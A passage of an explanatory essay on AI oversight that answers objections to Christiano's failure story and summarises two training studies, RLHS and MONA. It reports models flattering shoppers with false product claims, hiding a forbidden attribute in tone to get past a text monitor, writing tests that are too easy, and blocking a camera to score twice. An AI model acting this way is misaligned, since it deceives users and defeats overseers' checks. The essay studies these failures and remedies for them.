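Readers of Christiano's story asked why rival systems don't expose one another. A competitor's system could earn a high score by revealing a fraud, and firms already report each other to regulators. Christiano replied that the systems in the story do compete, and that people would gladly train a system to explain any danger they could understand. Exposure fails when the danger depends on interactions that people can't understand even after someone points out every risk, or when testing the claim would take far too many resources.

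A warning is useful only if it is more likely when there is a problem:

odds of a problem after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if there is a problem / chance of a warning if there is none)

If an auditor trained to be sceptical warns about every factory, the fraction is 1 and its warnings change nothing. People can raise the fraction by penalising false warnings, but only if they can check which warnings are false. In ordinary business they often can. For example, an approved supplier that accuses the marketplace of using an unvetted seller only has to name the seller. The objection is therefore strong for most of what the hospital does and much weaker for step 5 of the story. AI systems also don't always report on others when they could. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found no agent that had tried to alert a human, though most of those agents were copies of one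 model and lacked the reason a competitor would have to report them.

Christiano largely agrees with the objection that slower change would give people time to understand what is happening. The story spans about three years from the first strange developments to the end. In 2021 he guessed it would take three to 30 years, and he thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people could solve problems as they arose. But if people use the extra time only to add more sensors of the kind they already have, the hidden failures will remain.

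Some readers thought society would notice. One pointed out that even in today's most complicated technology, somebody understands each layer, and that reports would still measure how much performance each design delivers for its cost. Christiano answered that he worries about the kind of understanding such reports provide, because pushing down the number of near misses may turn them into catastrophes. Another reader compared this to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when even specialists admitted they did not fully understand products that were making them a lot of money. That suggests people may well notice that they don't understand something and carry on anyway.

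Readers also doubted that an automated car factory would hide a weapon in a steering wheel, which would add weight and cost without improving any score. One thought it more likely that the factory would leave out a part that no crash test requires, and that people would then die in accidents they would have survived in an old-fashioned car. Human engineers make the same mistake, and this reader expected automated factories to correct it within a week once somebody added the missing test. But people can add the test only after they connect the deaths to the missing part. Such an omission seems the most believable near-term version of the problem. It needs no deception, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would lead us to expect it.

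A system can know the difference between a measurement and the thing it measures without caring about that difference. This answers a last objection, that an intelligent system would know the difference, which Christiano agrees is true. Similarly, people know that evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, and they still value friendship and play for their own sake.

### Judging later, when the results are known

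If a system can make its work look good at review, reviewers could wait to judge it until they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three products has it. In the usual training method, an evaluator rates the chatbot straight after the conversation. Trained this way, the chatbot learned to please the customer, for example by claiming that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

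In the alternative method, a language model first simulates the purchase and its result. The evaluator gives a rating only after learning whether the television met the requirement. The simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. A large language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training, using 10,000 examples for each kind of advice.

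Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, with half the participants using each version. Participants rated the chatbot twice, and buyers could return the product after learning whether it met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
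| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so the best result is 1. The first row is the most important. Right after the conversation, people liked both chatbots about equally, although one was on average worse for them than buying nothing. A reviewer who never learned the results could not have told the chatbots apart by their ratings.

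Training on later ratings also made the model somewhat more truthful on standard tests unrelated to shopping. On one set of tests for invented facts, it scored an average of 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

The experiment used small models and a question with a simple answer, and the researchers note that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. A more basic limit is that participants learned the truth from the researchers, who had no stake in it, while the hospital learns about results from records that agents may have influenced. Christiano's characters also use delayed judgement. They penalise an adviser for a fraud that emerges a year later, and the systems respond by making sure that fraud never emerges.

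### Judging the plan instead of the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, take the opposite approach and stop rewarding the system for later results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action at step i according to

r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …

where r_i is the score for step i and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later scores less weight. An early action can therefore pay off by making a later step score well, whether through good work or through tampering. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only

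r_i + a_i

where a_i is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action actually led to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose the hospital's agent first writes a summary of an offer and then places an order, and a check of the summary affects the score for the order. With invented scores, and γ equal to 1:

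| Summary | Approval of the summary | Score for the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the seller's name | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Names the seller | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Ordinary training favours leaving out the seller's name, because a cheap but unvetted seller then passes the check. MONA trains the summary step only on the overseer's ratings of the summary, which are 0.6 without the name and 0.8 with it, so it favours naming the seller. The overseer doesn't need to know about the trick, as long as she rates the complete summary slightly higher.

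Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on loans. A model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor read everything it wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

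With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it received almost no penalties. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

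The experiment shows that a model can learn to get a forbidden fact past a monitor that sees all of its text. It is weaker evidence that penalizing a model for stating the fact openly causes it to hide the fact. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training began.

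They found a similar pattern in two other experiments. In one, a model wrote both program code and the tests for it. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured score was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on the researchers' own tests. In the other, an agent in a simple simulated grid earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the game after one block. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view and score twice, but with MONA it did not.

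Both parts of the method matter. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which builds on the grid test, explains that a short-sighted agent can still happen to find a way to cheat if cheating is rewarded immediately, and that an agent that plans far ahead can learn to manipulate the approval.

### Which remedy fits which problem

Combining the two approaches by basing the approval on results can undo MONA's benefit. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used its result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer whether the rewritten application seemed useful. The model in training soon learned to encode nationality in the tone again, because this led the fixed copy to the profitable decision. The researchers cite Liang and colleagues' work and argue that, for future superhuman systems, it is safer to judge plans beforehand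 and use other methods to counter flattery.

However, MONA leaves a serious gap for flattery, because a system can still gain approval with a single misleading step. Liang and colleagues' study shows how easily this can happen. Shoppers who had to rate the harmful chatbot without knowing the result gave it 3.74 out of 5. An overseer who approves plans without knowing their results would reward the same false promises. Waiting for the result works better when a system is persuasive but can't alter the result, while judging plans works better when the system can alter the result but the overseer is hard to fool.

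Giving the overseer more help also has risks. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting a prediction market estimate how useful an action will be. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in the tone and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

MONA can also make a system less capable, because the system won't learn good strategies that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Their language-model tests had only two steps and used a 2024 model, so they provide little evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first improve monitoring. But they compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection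 with a weak antibiotic, because whatever the monitor can't detect survives.

The hospital doesn't train models, but it can ask the company that supplies them which scores it used in training. The hospital can also decide how the clerk's findings are used. If they go straight back into the agents' scores, training will favour whatever she misses. The hospital can instead give them to a person who works out the cause and then changes the supplier list or the approval criteria. The agents will then improve more slowly, but none will score higher for writing a record that she misread.
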